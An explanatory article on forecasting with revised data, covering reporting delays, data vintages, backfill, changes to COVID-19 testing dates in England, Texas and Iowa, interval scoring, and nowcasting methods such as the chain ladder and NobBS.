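# Real-time forecasting with revised data: reporting delays, corrections and the latency of predictors

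## The dates behind every data point, and why published numbers change

Real-time forecasting means predicting with the data available on the day of the prediction, which in many fields are incomplete. A hospital reports Monday's admissions on Thursday and finds two more the following week. A statistical office estimates last month's employment from a sample of employers and replaces the estimate when fuller records come in. Anyone who downloads the series a year later gets better numbers than forecasters had at the time. Economists have studied this problem longest and supply much of the theory. Most of the measurements come from epidemic surveillance, where some data providers keep every version of what they publish.

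### Two dates for every value

The reference date of an observation is the date the measured event, such as a visit to a doctor, happened. The report date is the date a value for that observation became available to the forecaster. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms and defines the lag of a value as the report date minus the reference date. Latency is the lag of the first published value, which is how long a forecaster waits for any number.

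The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University runs Epidata, a public database of epidemic indicators that stores both dates. CMU Delphi's *Date Coding and Revisions* calls them the time value (when the events happened) and the issue date (when Delphi released the estimate). One indicator uses insurance claims to estimate the percentage of outpatient doctor visits related to COVID-19. The example here is the estimate for Pennsylvania on 1 May 2020 from that indicator's adjusted series. The May versions come from CMU Delphi's *Accessing versioned data*, and the July version comes from a companion guide, CMU Delphi's *versioned data*.

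| Issue date (2020) | Lag in days | Estimate for 1 May (% of visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | 6 | 2.58 |
| 8 May | 7 | 3.28 |
| 9 May | 8 | 3.32 |
| 12 May | 11 | 3.59 |
| 13 May | 12 | 3.63 |
| 14 May | 13 | 3.66 |
| 15 May | 14 | 3.66 |
| 4 July | 64 | 5.97 |

The estimate for 1 May was first published on 7 May, a latency of six days. Any change to a value after its first publication is a revision. Delphi attributes the revisions to this estimate to data about 1 May visits that arrived after 7 May. This kind of revision, in which late records fill in earlier reference dates, is called backfill. On 15 May a forecaster would have seen the estimate move by less than 0.01 points in a day and might well have thought it was settled, but by July it had risen another 63%.

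Delphi issued no update to this value on 10 or 11 May, so the 9 May version was still current on those days. Software has to carry the latest version forward explicitly. If a user requests only values issued at a lag of exactly seven days, the database returns nothing for 3 May, because that lag falls on 10 May, even though the 9 May estimate was usable.

Placing several reference dates side by side turns the series into a table with two time axes. The next table shows the claims indicator for California, using figures from CMU Delphi's *Work with archive objects and data revisions* and a workshop lecture by Delphi member McDonald (2025) in *Introduction to Panel Data in Epidemiology*.

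| Reference date | As of 2 June 2020 | As of 6 June 2020 | As of 1 June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2020 | missing | 2.14 | 2.75 |
| 2 June 2020 | missing | 1.96 | 2.57 |
| 3 June 2020 | future | 1.77 | 2.48 |
| 4 June 2020 | future | missing | 2.41 |
| 5 June 2020 | future | missing | 2.57 |

Each row of the table holds the history of one value, and each column holds a vintage, which is the whole data set as it stood on one date. Forecasters also call this as-of data. The usual line chart of a series plots only the most recent column.

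Provisional values are harder to notice than missing ones because they look like any other number, and a model will use them that way unless someone intervenes. On 6 June, the three available California values showed a fall of 17% in two days, whereas the vintage of a year later shows a fall of 10% over the same days. Zeros also need care. Tang and colleagues enter a zero for every lag before the first release, which suits their model but does not mean that nobody was ill.

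Economists keep the same kind of table. *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) describes one that Croushore and Tom Stark built at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, with vintages going back to November 1965. The values in a row can keep changing for decades. US output growth for the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2% (annualised) in the first vintage, up to 9.6% in vintages of 1981 and 1982, and 4.9% by 2004. Epidemiologists often replace the report date with the delay, which gives a reporting triangle, the starting point for estimating counts not yet reported.

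Some sources have no true reference date. CMU Delphi's *A Syndromic COVID-19 Indicator Based on Insurance Claims of Outpatient Visits* (2020) notes that two widely used trackers dated COVID-19 cases by their first public posting, so "new daily cases" often meant cases published that day. Insurance claims, by contrast, carry a date of service. Late records raise the counts for past days when data are organised by event date, but raise the count for the day of publication when data are organised by posting date. McDonald gives an example from Bexar County, Texas, where a backlog of reports in the summer of 2020 produced a spike in cases while other indicators continued to decline. Health agencies that move test results from the posting date to the specimen date, the day the sample was taken, can change the counts for many past days at once.

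### Why agencies revise

*Revisions Policy for Official Statistics* (Carson, Khawaja and Morrison, 2003), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists eight reasons for revising economic statistics. Most have a counterpart in health data.

Tang and colleagues attribute most revisions in epidemic surveillance data to reporting delays, and only a minimal portion to lost cases that were later found or to data entry errors. Late records usually raise a count, but they can raise or lower a percentage because its numerator and denominator fill in at different speeds.

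Reclassification changes a number even when every record arrived on time. A hospital may need some days and a test result to attribute an admission to a particular disease. Together, reclassification and delay make the most recent US hospital data quite unstable. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) compared the last value available to forecasters with its later version for weekly COVID-19 admissions by state in the 2024/25 season. The value changed by more than 25% in 18% of state-weeks and by 1% or less in 20%, so an average revision would describe neither group.

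Such percentages also depend on whether the revision is divided by the first reported value or the final one. *Flusion* (2024), a study of influenza forecasting, includes a revision of −39 admissions that amounts to 0.89 of the first value and 7.80 times the final one, so the count must have dropped from 44 to 5.

Corrections of plain errors follow no timetable, but changes of definition and method roughly do, because agencies tend to save them for a major revision every few years. When countries adopted the 1993 international standard for national accounts, for instance, they began to count software as investment. A new base year for prices can alter every figure in a series without adding any information about the past. In Croushore's data, real output for the first quarter of 1947 is 306.4 in the November 1965 vintage and 1,481.7 in the November 2003 vintage. A change of method can also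 build hindsight into a series. Croushore recalls that the US index of leading indicators gave no warning of the recession that began in November 1973, even in the September 1974 vintage. The Commerce Department then changed how it built the index, and the December 1989 vintage appears to predict that recession well.

Seasonal adjustment, which removes regular calendar patterns, causes revisions every year. Statisticians estimate the patterns from several years of data, so adding a new year changes the estimates for earlier years. Carson and colleagues note that the annual recalculation can change the seasonally adjusted US consumer price index for the previous five years.

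Benchmarking replaces a sample estimate with a much fuller count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates monthly payroll employment from a survey of employers. Once a year it replaces the March estimate with a count drawn mainly from unemployment-insurance records, which BLS says cover about 97% of the relevant jobs. In September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) gave a preliminary estimate of −911,000 jobs, or −0.6%, for the March 2025 revision. The average absolute revision over the previous ten years was 0.2%. The final revision was −862,000 before seasonal adjustment and −898,000 after it, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

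The IMF's guidance on quarterly national accounts advises agencies against delaying publication to reduce revisions, because accurate figures that arrive very late are less useful and because withholding known corrections damages trust once the public finds out. Early publication can, however, mislead anyone who reads too much into a first release. On 4 December 2026, BLS announced that US payrolls had shrunk by 6,000 in November, which Revell's *US economy unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported as a surprise. The same release cut September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026). Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) puts the average absolute revision between the first and third releases at 53,000 in 2025,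 so revisions could easily turn November's loss into a gain.

Revisions are more predictable for some series than for others. Croushore reports that revisions to US industrial production were partly predictable, while those to payroll employment were not. Economists call the first kind of revision "noise" and the second "news".

### When a value counts as final

Forecasters need a settled value to train and evaluate a model, but in real time nobody can tell whether the latest version is final. Tang and colleagues found that COVID-19 claims numbers with a reference date of 1 August 2021 took more than 180 days to stop changing in most US states. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (2021) reports that claims-based indicators are typically within 5% of the finalised value after roughly 30 days. Both findings can be right, because a number may come close to its final value long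 before it stops changing.

Researchers therefore have to choose when to call a value "final", and they choose differently. The software function *revision analysis* measures how long a value takes to come within an adjustable threshold, here 20%, of its latest version and stay there. By that standard, the Pennsylvania estimate had not settled after 14 days, when it was still 39% below the July figure. Tang and colleagues instead set a target lag for each source and treat the value at that lag as final. They use 60 days for insurance claims, 45 for antigen tests and 14 for confirmed cases in Massachusetts, where more than 90% of cases are reported within a week.

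They explain that they chose a target lag of 60 days over a longer one because the newest example a model can learn from is as old as the lag. A lag of 180 days would bring the target nearer to the truth, but the model would learn how reporting worked half a year ago. With a short lag, the model may learn to predict a number that is still provisional. This is a practical risk for claims, which settle slowly. A study that reports errors against "final" data should state the lag or the retrieval date it used.

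### Forecasts, nowcasts and hindcasts

On any given day, some events have been reported, some have happened but are still unreported, and some are yet to come. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) shows all three groups in one table. A forecast predicts events still to come, while a nowcast estimates the final value for the present or recent past, where the events have happened but the count is incomplete. Tang and colleagues use "nowcast" for estimates that may draw on any current data, and "data revision forecasting" when the only input is the series' own preliminary values.

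A hindcast is a forecast made retrospectively for a past date, usually to test a model. It can use the data vintage from that date or a later one, and the results may differ greatly. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* used a later vintage to compare models in an idealised setting. Its hindcasts of hospital admissions used data retrieved on 26 July 2022 for outcomes up to 26 June, so the newest outcomes had one month to be revised. The paper notes that some may have changed after that.

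### Scoring a forecast

Many epidemic forecasts consist of a median and several intervals. An 80% interval, for example, is a range that should contain the outcome four times in five. The usual measure of their quality is the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out in detail. Lower is better. For an interval that leaves out a probability α (0.2 for an 80% interval), the first step is

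interval score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses it.

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. The WIS then combines all K intervals with the error of the median:

WIS = [½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½).

The weighted interval score (WIS) penalizes a wide interval even when it contains the outcome, and penalizes a narrow one heavily when it misses. Forecasters who want a good score do best to state what they believe. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects predictions from many teams, uses 11 intervals. If a forecast gives only a median, the WIS is the absolute error.

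The WIS has the same units as the data, so a score of 30 for hospital admissions means something like an error of 30 admissions. Tang and colleagues compute it on a log scale, where a score of 0.10 corresponds to a relative error of about 10%, so their scores can't be compared with scores on the original scale.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a median of 100 admissions with a single 80% interval from 80 to 130, and the hospital first reports 120. The outcome is inside the interval, so the interval score is the interval's width, 50, and the weighted interval score (WIS) is (½ × 20 + 0.1 × 50) ÷ 1.5 = 10. Late records then raise the outcome to 150, 20 above the top of the interval. The interval score becomes 50 + 10 × 20 = 250, and the WIS of the same forecast rises to (½ × 50 + 0.1 × 250) ÷ 1.5, or about 33.

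## Testing data: specimen dates, report dates and corrections

A diagnostic test has several dates attached to it by the time it appears in a public file, and a health agency has to choose one for its daily counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some agencies chose badly and others changed which date they used partway through. Saved copies of the old files show how this affected the counts.

### From swab to public file

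Suppose a nurse swabs a patient on a Monday. The test might then proceed like this:

| Step | Day | Date it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse takes the swab | Monday | Specimen date |
| The laboratory receives it | Tuesday | Receipt date |
| The laboratory gets a result | Wednesday | Result date |
| The health department receives the result | Friday | Date reported to the department |
| The department adds it to the public file | Saturday | Report date, in the forecaster's sense |

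The result has a five-day lag. Agencies often use "date reported" for the day they received the result, which may be before anyone outside the agency could see it.

Any of these steps can be delayed. Iowa State University's *Update on COVID-19 testing at Iowa State* (2020) describes a campus laboratory that normally returned results within 24 hours. Power cuts on a Monday and Tuesday delayed results until Thursday, and the university expected a further delay before positive cases appeared in the state's figures. A state file combines many such sources. Texas, for example, drew on more than 600 laboratories and other testing providers, 600 hospitals and 57 local health bodies.

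A series may also mix different kinds of date under one label. For influenza, the Texas Department of State Health Services' *2019-2020 Texas Influenza Surveillance Activity* (2020) uses the specimen date when the state knows it and the laboratory's receipt date otherwise. Washington State dated COVID-19 cases by their arrival at the health department until 16 June 2020, then switched to the date of a person's first positive result. According to the Washington State Department of Health's *Technical Notes*, the switch shifted less than 10% of case counts.

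### Counting by report date or by specimen date

If a swab taken on Tuesday is reported positive on Friday, the case is added to Friday's count in a report-date series and to Tuesday's in a specimen-date series. Report-date series are convenient because agencies rarely revise them and the latest day always has a count, but they depend on how fast offices process records as well as how fast a disease spreads. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, separated these two effects using COVID-19 deaths in the United Kingdom. The deaths followed a strong weekly cycle, with low counts on Sundays and Mondays, when grouped by the day the national database recorded them, but showed no evidence of one when grouped by the date on the death certificate.

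People take fewer tests at weekends. Bergman, Sella and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data Reflect Diagnostic and Reporting*, studied New York City, which dated cases by when they occurred. The number of tests there fell on Sundays and peaked in midweek. The number of positive tests followed almost the same pattern, and the two series had a correlation of 0.96 after the researchers divided each by its seven-day average. Dating cases by specimen therefore removes the weekly pattern caused by reporting but not the one caused by testing. A seven-day average smooths out both, although Gallagher and colleagues point out that it also delays the appearance of a new trend.

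The main drawback of specimen dating is that counts for the most recent days are always incomplete. Jersakova, Lomax and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian imputation of COVID-19 positive test counts for nowcasting under reporting lag*, found that counts for English local authorities took about four days to reach their final value, almost always by rising. For Leeds, the report of 14 December 2020 changed the counts for 10 December onwards but not for earlier days. Official summaries omitted the days whose counts were not yet final. Statistical models can estimate the missing part of the counts, but the pace of reporting varied. In Manchester, the share of tests reported after two or three days was erratic in October 2020 and became more predictable in November.

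Washington State shaded the latest 10 days grey on most of its charts, choosing that period so that 90% of the data would be in. It waited longer than England did, even though its standard of completeness was looser. The comparison is rough because Washington used the same period for most of its measures, not only for tests.

Counts for past days can also go down. On 9 September 2020, Florida's state report gave 2,352 cases for the previous day, and a day later it gave 2,337 for the same date. Removing duplicates or moving cases to another date could explain the drop, but late records alone could not. A model that allows only upward revisions would therefore miss this 0.6% decrease.

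### England's 15,841 late cases

On the night of Friday 2 October 2020, Public Health England (PHE), then the national health agency, discovered that some positive results were missing from its daily figures. Baroness Harding, who ran the contact-tracing service, wrote in a letter on the UK Parliament website that some of the Excel files carrying results to the central system had exceeded their size limit and failed to upload.

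Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) puts the number of missing cases at 15,841. Of these, 11,968 should have appeared between 30 September and 2 October, or nearly 4,000 a day. PHE added the whole backlog to the next two days' figures. The UK's daily count rose from 6,968 on Friday to 12,872 on Saturday and 22,961 on Sunday. Dawn's *Britain's coronavirus cases rise sharply to record level* (2020) gives the previous record as 7,143. A note on the government's dashboard, quoted by the Times & Star, called both days' counts by publication date "artificially high".

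The published series had more than tripled in two days. Excluding the backlog, the weekend's total was 19,992, or about 10,000 a day. If the missing cases had been spread evenly over the three days, Friday's figure would have been about 11,000, and the series would not have jumped over the weekend.

In a specimen-date series, the same cases were counted in late September and caused no spike. PA News' *What the daily figures on new Covid-19 cases do* reports that after the correction the seven-day average for 1 October was 8,688 by specimen date and 6,260 by report date. The two averages were similar at the start of September but began to diverge during the month, and the missing files widened the gap.

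Harding argued that the failure had not affected local decisions, because analysts already allowed for a lag in specimen dates and so relied little on the days with most of the missing cases. This argument is reasonable for the 11,968 most recent cases but less so for the other 3,873, which should have been public by 29 September. The official accounts also give different dates for the cases. The dashboard gave specimen dates between 25 September and 2 October, whereas Harding wrote that testing had identified the cases between 24 September and 1 October. Anyone restoring the cases by hand would therefore have needed the individual records.

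### How corrections rewrite the past

If a backlog causes a spike in a report-date series, the publisher can later spread the extra cases over the days to which they probably belong. Johns Hopkins University, whose case counts many US forecasters used, did this regularly. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) write in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* that these counts were available after one day but were revised often and unpredictably, while revisions to insurance claims followed a regular pattern.

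Their example is the hospital region around Charlotte, North Carolina, whose case rates they followed through successive versions from 28 September to 19 October 2020. For three weeks, Johns Hopkins did not revise the published values, while a spike formed near the end of the series. On 19 October, a single correction lowered the spike and changed all the earlier values. A forecaster working the day before would have seen a sharp rise in cases and no past revisions that gave reason to doubt it.

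Some redistributions cover months. Massachusetts reported a batch of probable cases on 12 June 2020, and Johns Hopkins later spread them over 15 April to 11 June to match revised state records, according to *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data*. Texas announced on 11 December 2020 that it had added probable cases to its daily data. Within four days, Johns Hopkins CSSE (2020), the centre that kept the counts, had logged their redistribution back to 1 November.

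Spreading a backlog preserves the total, but the daily pattern is partly a guess unless someone knows the true dates. Johns Hopkins tried to move large backlogs of COVID-19 deaths only where it knew when the deaths had happened or when they should have been reported. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* notes that some other anomalies stayed in the final data, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used to score its teams. A good forecast could therefore score poorly because an office had cleared its backlog that week.

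Reclassification can change counts that are many months old. In spring 2021, the Arizona Department of Health Services added about 625 cases in Gila, Graham and Navajo counties after learning what type of test each person had taken. All of them counted as new on a single Friday, so they looked like an outbreak when plotted by report date. But 73% came from positive tests between November and February, and none from March or April, so most of them slightly raised the previous winter's peak when plotted by specimen date.

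A new data supplier can have the same effect. One weekly update from the Arizona Department of Health Services contained more than 20,000 newly reported cases, but about 3,500 were old cases from a provider that had just begun reporting electronically. The department's count by week of testing showed a slight decrease for the latest week. A change in which tests count can also add old cases. Iowa at first left positive antigen tests, a rapid type, out of its case count. On 27 August 2020 it added an estimated 1,377 earlier cases found by these tests, according to Iowa State University Extension's *Covid-19 in Iowa*.

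Agencies also have to decide whether to count people or specimens, since someone who takes five tests in a month could add one or five to the total. On 25 August 2020, Washington State switched from individuals tested to total tests. It counted a person's tests on the same day as one and ignored any test after their first positive result. The state recalculated the whole series, so its chart showed no break, but every copy saved before that date still contained the number of people tested.

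### Why test positivity can be revised either way

Test positivity, the number of positive tests divided by all tests, is meant to show whether cases are rising because the disease is spreading or because more tests are being done. It partly corrects for testing volume. Bergman and colleagues found no clear weekly cycle in positivity in New York or Los Angeles, although the number of positive tests had one. But the correction works only if positive and negative results arrive at the same speed.

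Suppose 1,000 people take a test on one day and 100 are positive, so the final positivity is 10%. Laboratories report positives faster than negatives, and after two days the department has 60 positives in 400 tests, or 15%.

| | Positive | All tests | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported after two days | 60 | 400 | 15.0% |
| Reported later | 40 | 600 | 6.7% |
| Final | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

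Both counts rise, yet positivity falls by a third. If the two batches had arrived in the opposite order, the first figure would have been 6.7% and the revision would have been upward. In general, if the first P positives in N tests are followed by p positives in n tests,

(P + p) ÷ (N + n) is greater than P ÷ N exactly when p ÷ n is greater than P ÷ N.

Late results raise positivity only if they contain a larger share of positives than the earlier ones. To correct the percentage, a forecaster therefore needs to know both the share of tests that have been reported and the share of positives that have been reported, for example 40% of tests and 60% of positives. Models for revised fractions have to account for both.

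Washington State reported that late entry of negative results was a continuing problem and affected some counties more than others. In Webster County, Iowa, a clinic failed to report up to 3,000 negative results. County officials said the omission had inflated the local positivity rate and led the Fort Dodge school district to postpone the start of term needlessly.

### Texas changes its dates

Until September 2020, Texas calculated its positivity rate by dividing new confirmed cases by new molecular test results over the past seven days. A case and its test result could enter the calculation at different times, and neither had to come from a recent swab. On 14 September the state began to rely mainly on positivity by specimen date (Texas Department of State Health Services, *Texas expands and improves measures of COVID-19 positivity rate*, 2020). The Texas Tribune's *Share of positive COVID-19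 cases as Texas reopened was higher than originally* (2020) compared the two methods for the spring and summer. The August figures below come from Reform Austin's *State Changes COVID-19 Reporting Method to Improve Accuracy*.

| Time in 2020 | Old method | By specimen date |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | 5.84% | 8.4% |
| Low point in May | 4.27% | 5.81% |
| 26 June | 13.7% | 18.5% |
| July peak | 17.4% (mid-July) | 21% (early July) |
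| Mid-August | over 24% | about half as much |

The old rate was too low while the epidemic grew. Rajesh Nandy, a biostatistician whom the Tribune interviewed, blamed the reporting lag, because cases that reached the state late came from an earlier, smaller stage of the epidemic. In August the rate became too high, when Texas cleared some 350,000 test results that had built up before an upgrade of its computer system, and cases and tests no longer matched.

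The department defended the old rate as a reliable guide to the trend until August. That is fair for the trend's direction, but the level was wrong throughout, and officials were comparing the level with fixed thresholds. Governor Greg Abbott had called 10% a "warning flag". In early May, as Texas reopened, the old rate was close to the World Health Organization's recommended 5% ceiling for easing restrictions, while the new rate was close to 10%.

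The new method also replaced confirmed cases with positive test results and excluded duplicates, so dates don't account for all of the difference. The published comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The department told users that, under the new method, rates for past days would change as more results arrived.

### Iowa moves people to the wrong month

In August 2020, Iowa required schools to teach at least half their classes in person unless their county's test positivity rate reached 15% over 14 days. But the state's records gave each person a single date, the day the health department first received a test result for them. Someone who tested negative in March and positive in August was therefore graphed as a March case, according to a department epidemiologist's email quoted in Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa Has Been Putting The Wrong Date On Some Coronavirus Cases* (2020).

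The email was a reply to Dana Jones, a nurse practitioner who had been saving the state's figures since May. Bleeding Heartland, an Iowa politics blog, published a comparison of her copies. The 14 August version contained 2,396 more cases up to 27 May than the version saved on 27 May. The count for 20 May had risen from 354 to 433. Many of the added infections had happened in the summer, but the revisions looked like backfill with a lag of almost three months. A model trained on them would have greatly overestimated how long Iowa's laboratories took to report results.

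The blog expected the error to make recent positivity too low because it assumed that positive results had moved to earlier months while the number of people tested had not changed. For one week in Hardin County, the state showed 11 cases among 137 people tested, or 8%, but the county had counted 20 cases, which would have made positivity 14.5%. Two days later, the governor's office disclosed that negative results had moved as well. Iowa Public Radio's *Reynolds' Office* (2020) quotes the office's explanation that a person's latest result, "whether positive or negative", had received the date of the first.

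The correction lowered positivity in about 80% of counties. Associated Press' *Iowa tries to fix data error that backdated COVID-19 results* (2020) reports that positivity in Humboldt County, which had been the highest in the state at more than 22%, dropped to 8.9% overnight. In most counties, the tests restored to recent weeks must therefore have contained a smaller share of positives than those already there. Positivity in Plymouth County rose from 14.4% to 16.3%, crossing the threshold for schools, according to Ramm's *Top public health official defends state's coronavirus tracking, promises transparency* (2020). The day after the correction, the Associated Press (2020) reported that Iowa's medical director had known about the problem since late July, before the state published the county rates on 6 August.

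The new rule brought a different kind of revision. Jones found that by 30 August the number of individuals tested between 1 March and 16 August had fallen by 25,242 since the correction and was still falling each day. Little Village, an Iowa magazine, reported that the department had not answered her questions about the decline. A rule that counts each person once, on the date of the latest test, would have this effect, because each repeat test removes the person from an earlier day's count. In December the state added total tests to its website alongside individuals tested (Iowa HHS, 2020).

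### What to do when a source changes its dating rule

A forecaster should treat the figures under the new rule as a new series, even if the file and column names stay the same. The difference between the last version under the old rule and the first under the new one isn't backfill, so the forecaster must exclude it from any data used to estimate how counts normally grow. Otherwise, the model will predict a similar jump again.

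The forecaster next needs to know whether the agency recalculated its past figures. If it did, as Washington did with its test counts, a current download is consistent throughout and can be used to study trends. Earlier versions of the data followed the old rule, however, so comparing them with the current download can't show how quickly figures fill in under the new one. If the agency changed only new records, the series has a break on the date of the change, and the model should either start after that date or allow for a change in level.

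Some agencies publish both versions for a while. Texas kept its old rate and a rate by laboratory reporting date beside the new one until December 2020, when the Texas Department of State Health Services (2020) announced that it would retire them. Readers can compare the versions directly during such an overlap, but a single factor may not convert one to the other. In Texas, the old rate was about a quarter too low in late June and roughly twice too high in mid-August.

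Latency and the time to completion need to be measured again, especially after a switch from report dates to specimen dates, because the newest value used to be complete and now is not. If the model is not adjusted, its input will show cases falling at the end of the series every day. With a target lag of 14 days, the first complete example arrives two weeks after the switch. Until there are enough complete examples, it is safer to drop the latest days, whose counts are still changing, although the forecast must then rely on older data.

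Texas positivity for 26 June was 13.7% under the old rule and 18.5% under the new one. Scoring a forecast made under the old rule against the 18.5% figure would penalise the team for not using a definition that did not yet exist.

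## Estimating counts that have not yet been reported

Right truncation causes the false fall at the end of a specimen-date series. On any given day, the data include an event only if its reporting delay is no longer than the time since it happened. For example, a test result that takes two weeks to be reported is in the data if the test was taken three weeks ago, but not if it was taken yesterday.

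*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most health agencies either publish the incomplete curve or cut off its last days. Those days matter most. Nowcasting methods instead estimate how many reports are still to come.

### The reporting triangle and the chain ladder

A reporting triangle has one row for each reference date and one column for each delay. The cells at the bottom right are empty because those reports have not arrived. In this invented example, the counts are cumulative, so they grow from left to right in each row.

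| Specimen date | Same day | Within 1 day | Within 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Tuesday | 60 | 96 | 120 |
| Wednesday | 66 | 108 | |
| Thursday | 72 | | |

Suppose it is Thursday evening and every report arrives within two days. The latest counts for Monday to Thursday are 100, 120, 108 and 72, so cases appear to have fallen by 40% since Tuesday.

The chain-ladder method, which actuaries developed for insurance claims, fills the empty cells by assuming that recent rows will grow as earlier rows did. Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all have counts for the same day and for one day later. Together they grew from 50 + 60 + 66 = 176 to 80 + 96 + 108 = 284, a factor of 284/176, or about 1.61. Only Monday and Tuesday have complete rows, and between one and two days they grew from 176 to 220, a factor of 220/176, or 1.25. The estimates are then

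Wednesday: 108 × 1.25 = 135

Thursday: 72 × 284/176 × 1.25 ≈ 145.

The corrected series is 100, 120, 135 and 145, so counts have risen 21% since Tuesday, although the reported figures appear to fall. The rise is also visible in the first column, where the same-day counts go from 50 to 72. Counts at the same delay are comparable as long as the speed of reporting stays the same.

The growth factors can also be expressed as shares. About 49.6% of cases arrive on the same day, 30.4% a day later and 20% after two days. Dividing Thursday's 72 by 0.496 again gives 145. Calculating the shares from all the reports received so far would overstate the same-day share, because Wednesday's and Thursday's slower reports are still missing. Of the 400 reports in the triangle, 248 arrived on the same day, which is 62%. Using that share would put Thursday at 116, below Tuesday's count, and the rise would disappear.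 The chain ladder avoids this error by comparing two delays only on days with data for both.

The method mainly assumes that the pattern of delays is the same for every day in the table and that no reports arrive after the maximum delay. It assumes nothing about the course of the epidemic, so Thursday's estimate depends only on Thursday's 72 reports and the growth factors. One more same-day report would raise the estimate by two, and with no reports the estimate would be zero.

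### A range from past errors

The figure of 145 comes without a measure of its uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues built baselinenowcast, a software package based on the chain ladder, which estimates that uncertainty from past errors. For each of many past dates, the software hides everything reported after that date, makes a nowcast and compares it with the later reports.

The package then fits a negative binomial distribution, which describes counts that vary widely around their mean, to the results for each horizon (the number of days between the reference date and the nowcast). It draws many possible values for the unreported count and adds each to the count already reported. For Thursday, the draws would vary around 73, and no total could be below the 72 cases already known.

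By default, the package uses a history three times as long as the maximum delay. With a maximum of 40 days, it uses 120 days of data, half to estimate the delays for each nowcast and the rest to provide past dates for testing. That much data may not be available early in an outbreak. Users can borrow delays from another region or age group if they have too little data, although the borrowed delays may be wrong.

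### Modelling the epidemic and its delays together

Many probabilistic models begin with a simple product:

expected reports for day t at delay d = λ(t) × p(d),

where λ(t) is the expected final count for day t and p(d) is the probability that a report takes d days. With the shares above and an expected final count of 145 for Thursday, the model would expect 72 reports on Thursday, 44 on Friday and 29 on Saturday. The actual numbers vary around these expectations, following a Poisson distribution (whose variance equals its mean) or a negative binomial one.

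Delays can also take a hazard form. The hazard h(d) is the probability that a case is reported after d days, given that it was not reported earlier. The two forms are connected by

p(d) = h(d) × [1 − p(0) − p(1) − … − p(d − 1)].

In the example, the same-day hazard, h(0), is 0.496. About half of the cases then remain, and 60% of those arrive the next day, so h(1) is 0.60. The hazard for the last day is 1 because every remaining case must arrive by then.

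Hazards are useful because they can depend on the calendar. Höhle and an der Heiden, in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, estimated daily hospital admissions for a severe kidney complication during a large food-borne outbreak. On 23 May 2011, the authorities asked local offices to pass on suspected cases without the usual quality checks. Their model can represent this by adding a term to the log odds of the hazard from that date:

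log[h ÷ (1 − h)] = baseline for delay d + effect of the new procedure.

The same approach can allow for weekdays when offices process fewer reports. However, the modeller has to know when a change happened, which is often unclear in real time.

Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing (NobBS), which McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, introduced, adds a link between successive weeks. Infections this week depend on infections last week, so a sudden jump is less likely than a gradual change. On a log scale, the model is

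log(expected reports) = α(t) + log β(d), with α(t) = α(t − 1) + a random step.

Here β(d) is the delay probability and α(t) is the log of the expected final count. The software estimates both, along with the typical step size, and draws 10,000 samples from their joint distribution given the data. The intervals come from the spread of these samples. Because the model links weeks, NobBS can produce an estimate even for a week with no reports, but it assumes that delay probabilities are constant within a moving window of recent weeks.

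McGough and colleagues compared NobBS with Höhle and an der Heiden's approach on two diseases with very different reporting delays. Only 4% of dengue cases in Puerto Rico reached the system in the week symptoms began, compared with 82% of visits for influenza-like illness in the United States. Höhle and an der Heiden's approach gave no estimate in 45% of the 989 weeks in the dengue test because no cases had yet been reported. In the weeks when both methods gave estimates, the relative root mean square error was 0.46 for NobBS and 1.24 for the older approach.

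For influenza-like illness, the older approach had a slightly smaller relative error than NobBS (0.062 against 0.074). But its 95% intervals did not contain the final count in any of the 170 weeks, while the NobBS intervals contained it in all of them. The NobBS intervals were too wide, but a health department would probably still prefer them. The comparison did not use the older approach's option for delays that change on known dates, which might have improved its results.

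Another package, epinowcast, combines a random walk for the expected count with flexible hazards. According to its *Model definition and implementation*, a hazard can depend on both the reference date and the report date. A change in testing practice might affect everyone tested on one day, whereas a closed office delays reports for many earlier days at once. By default, delays follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail. The package estimates the delays and the epidemic together, so uncertainty about one carries over into the other. As in baselinenowcast, the final estimate combines known reports with simulated ones.

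### Eight models in real time

The German COVID-19 Nowcast Hub tested such models in real time, collecting daily nowcasts from eight teams between 22 November 2021 and 29 April 2022 (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*). Each team estimated the final hospitalisation incidences for the current day and the previous 28 days. The organisers published the scoring rules in advance so that nobody could choose a favourable measure after seeing the results.

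Germany's seven-day count of COVID-19 hospitalisations was unusually difficult to estimate because it dated each patient by the registration of the positive test rather than by admission. Someone who tested positive on 1 December and entered hospital two weeks later was therefore added to the figure for 1 December. The first published values contained only 50–60% of the eventual total. About 85% had been reported after 14 days, and more than 3% was still missing after 70 days.
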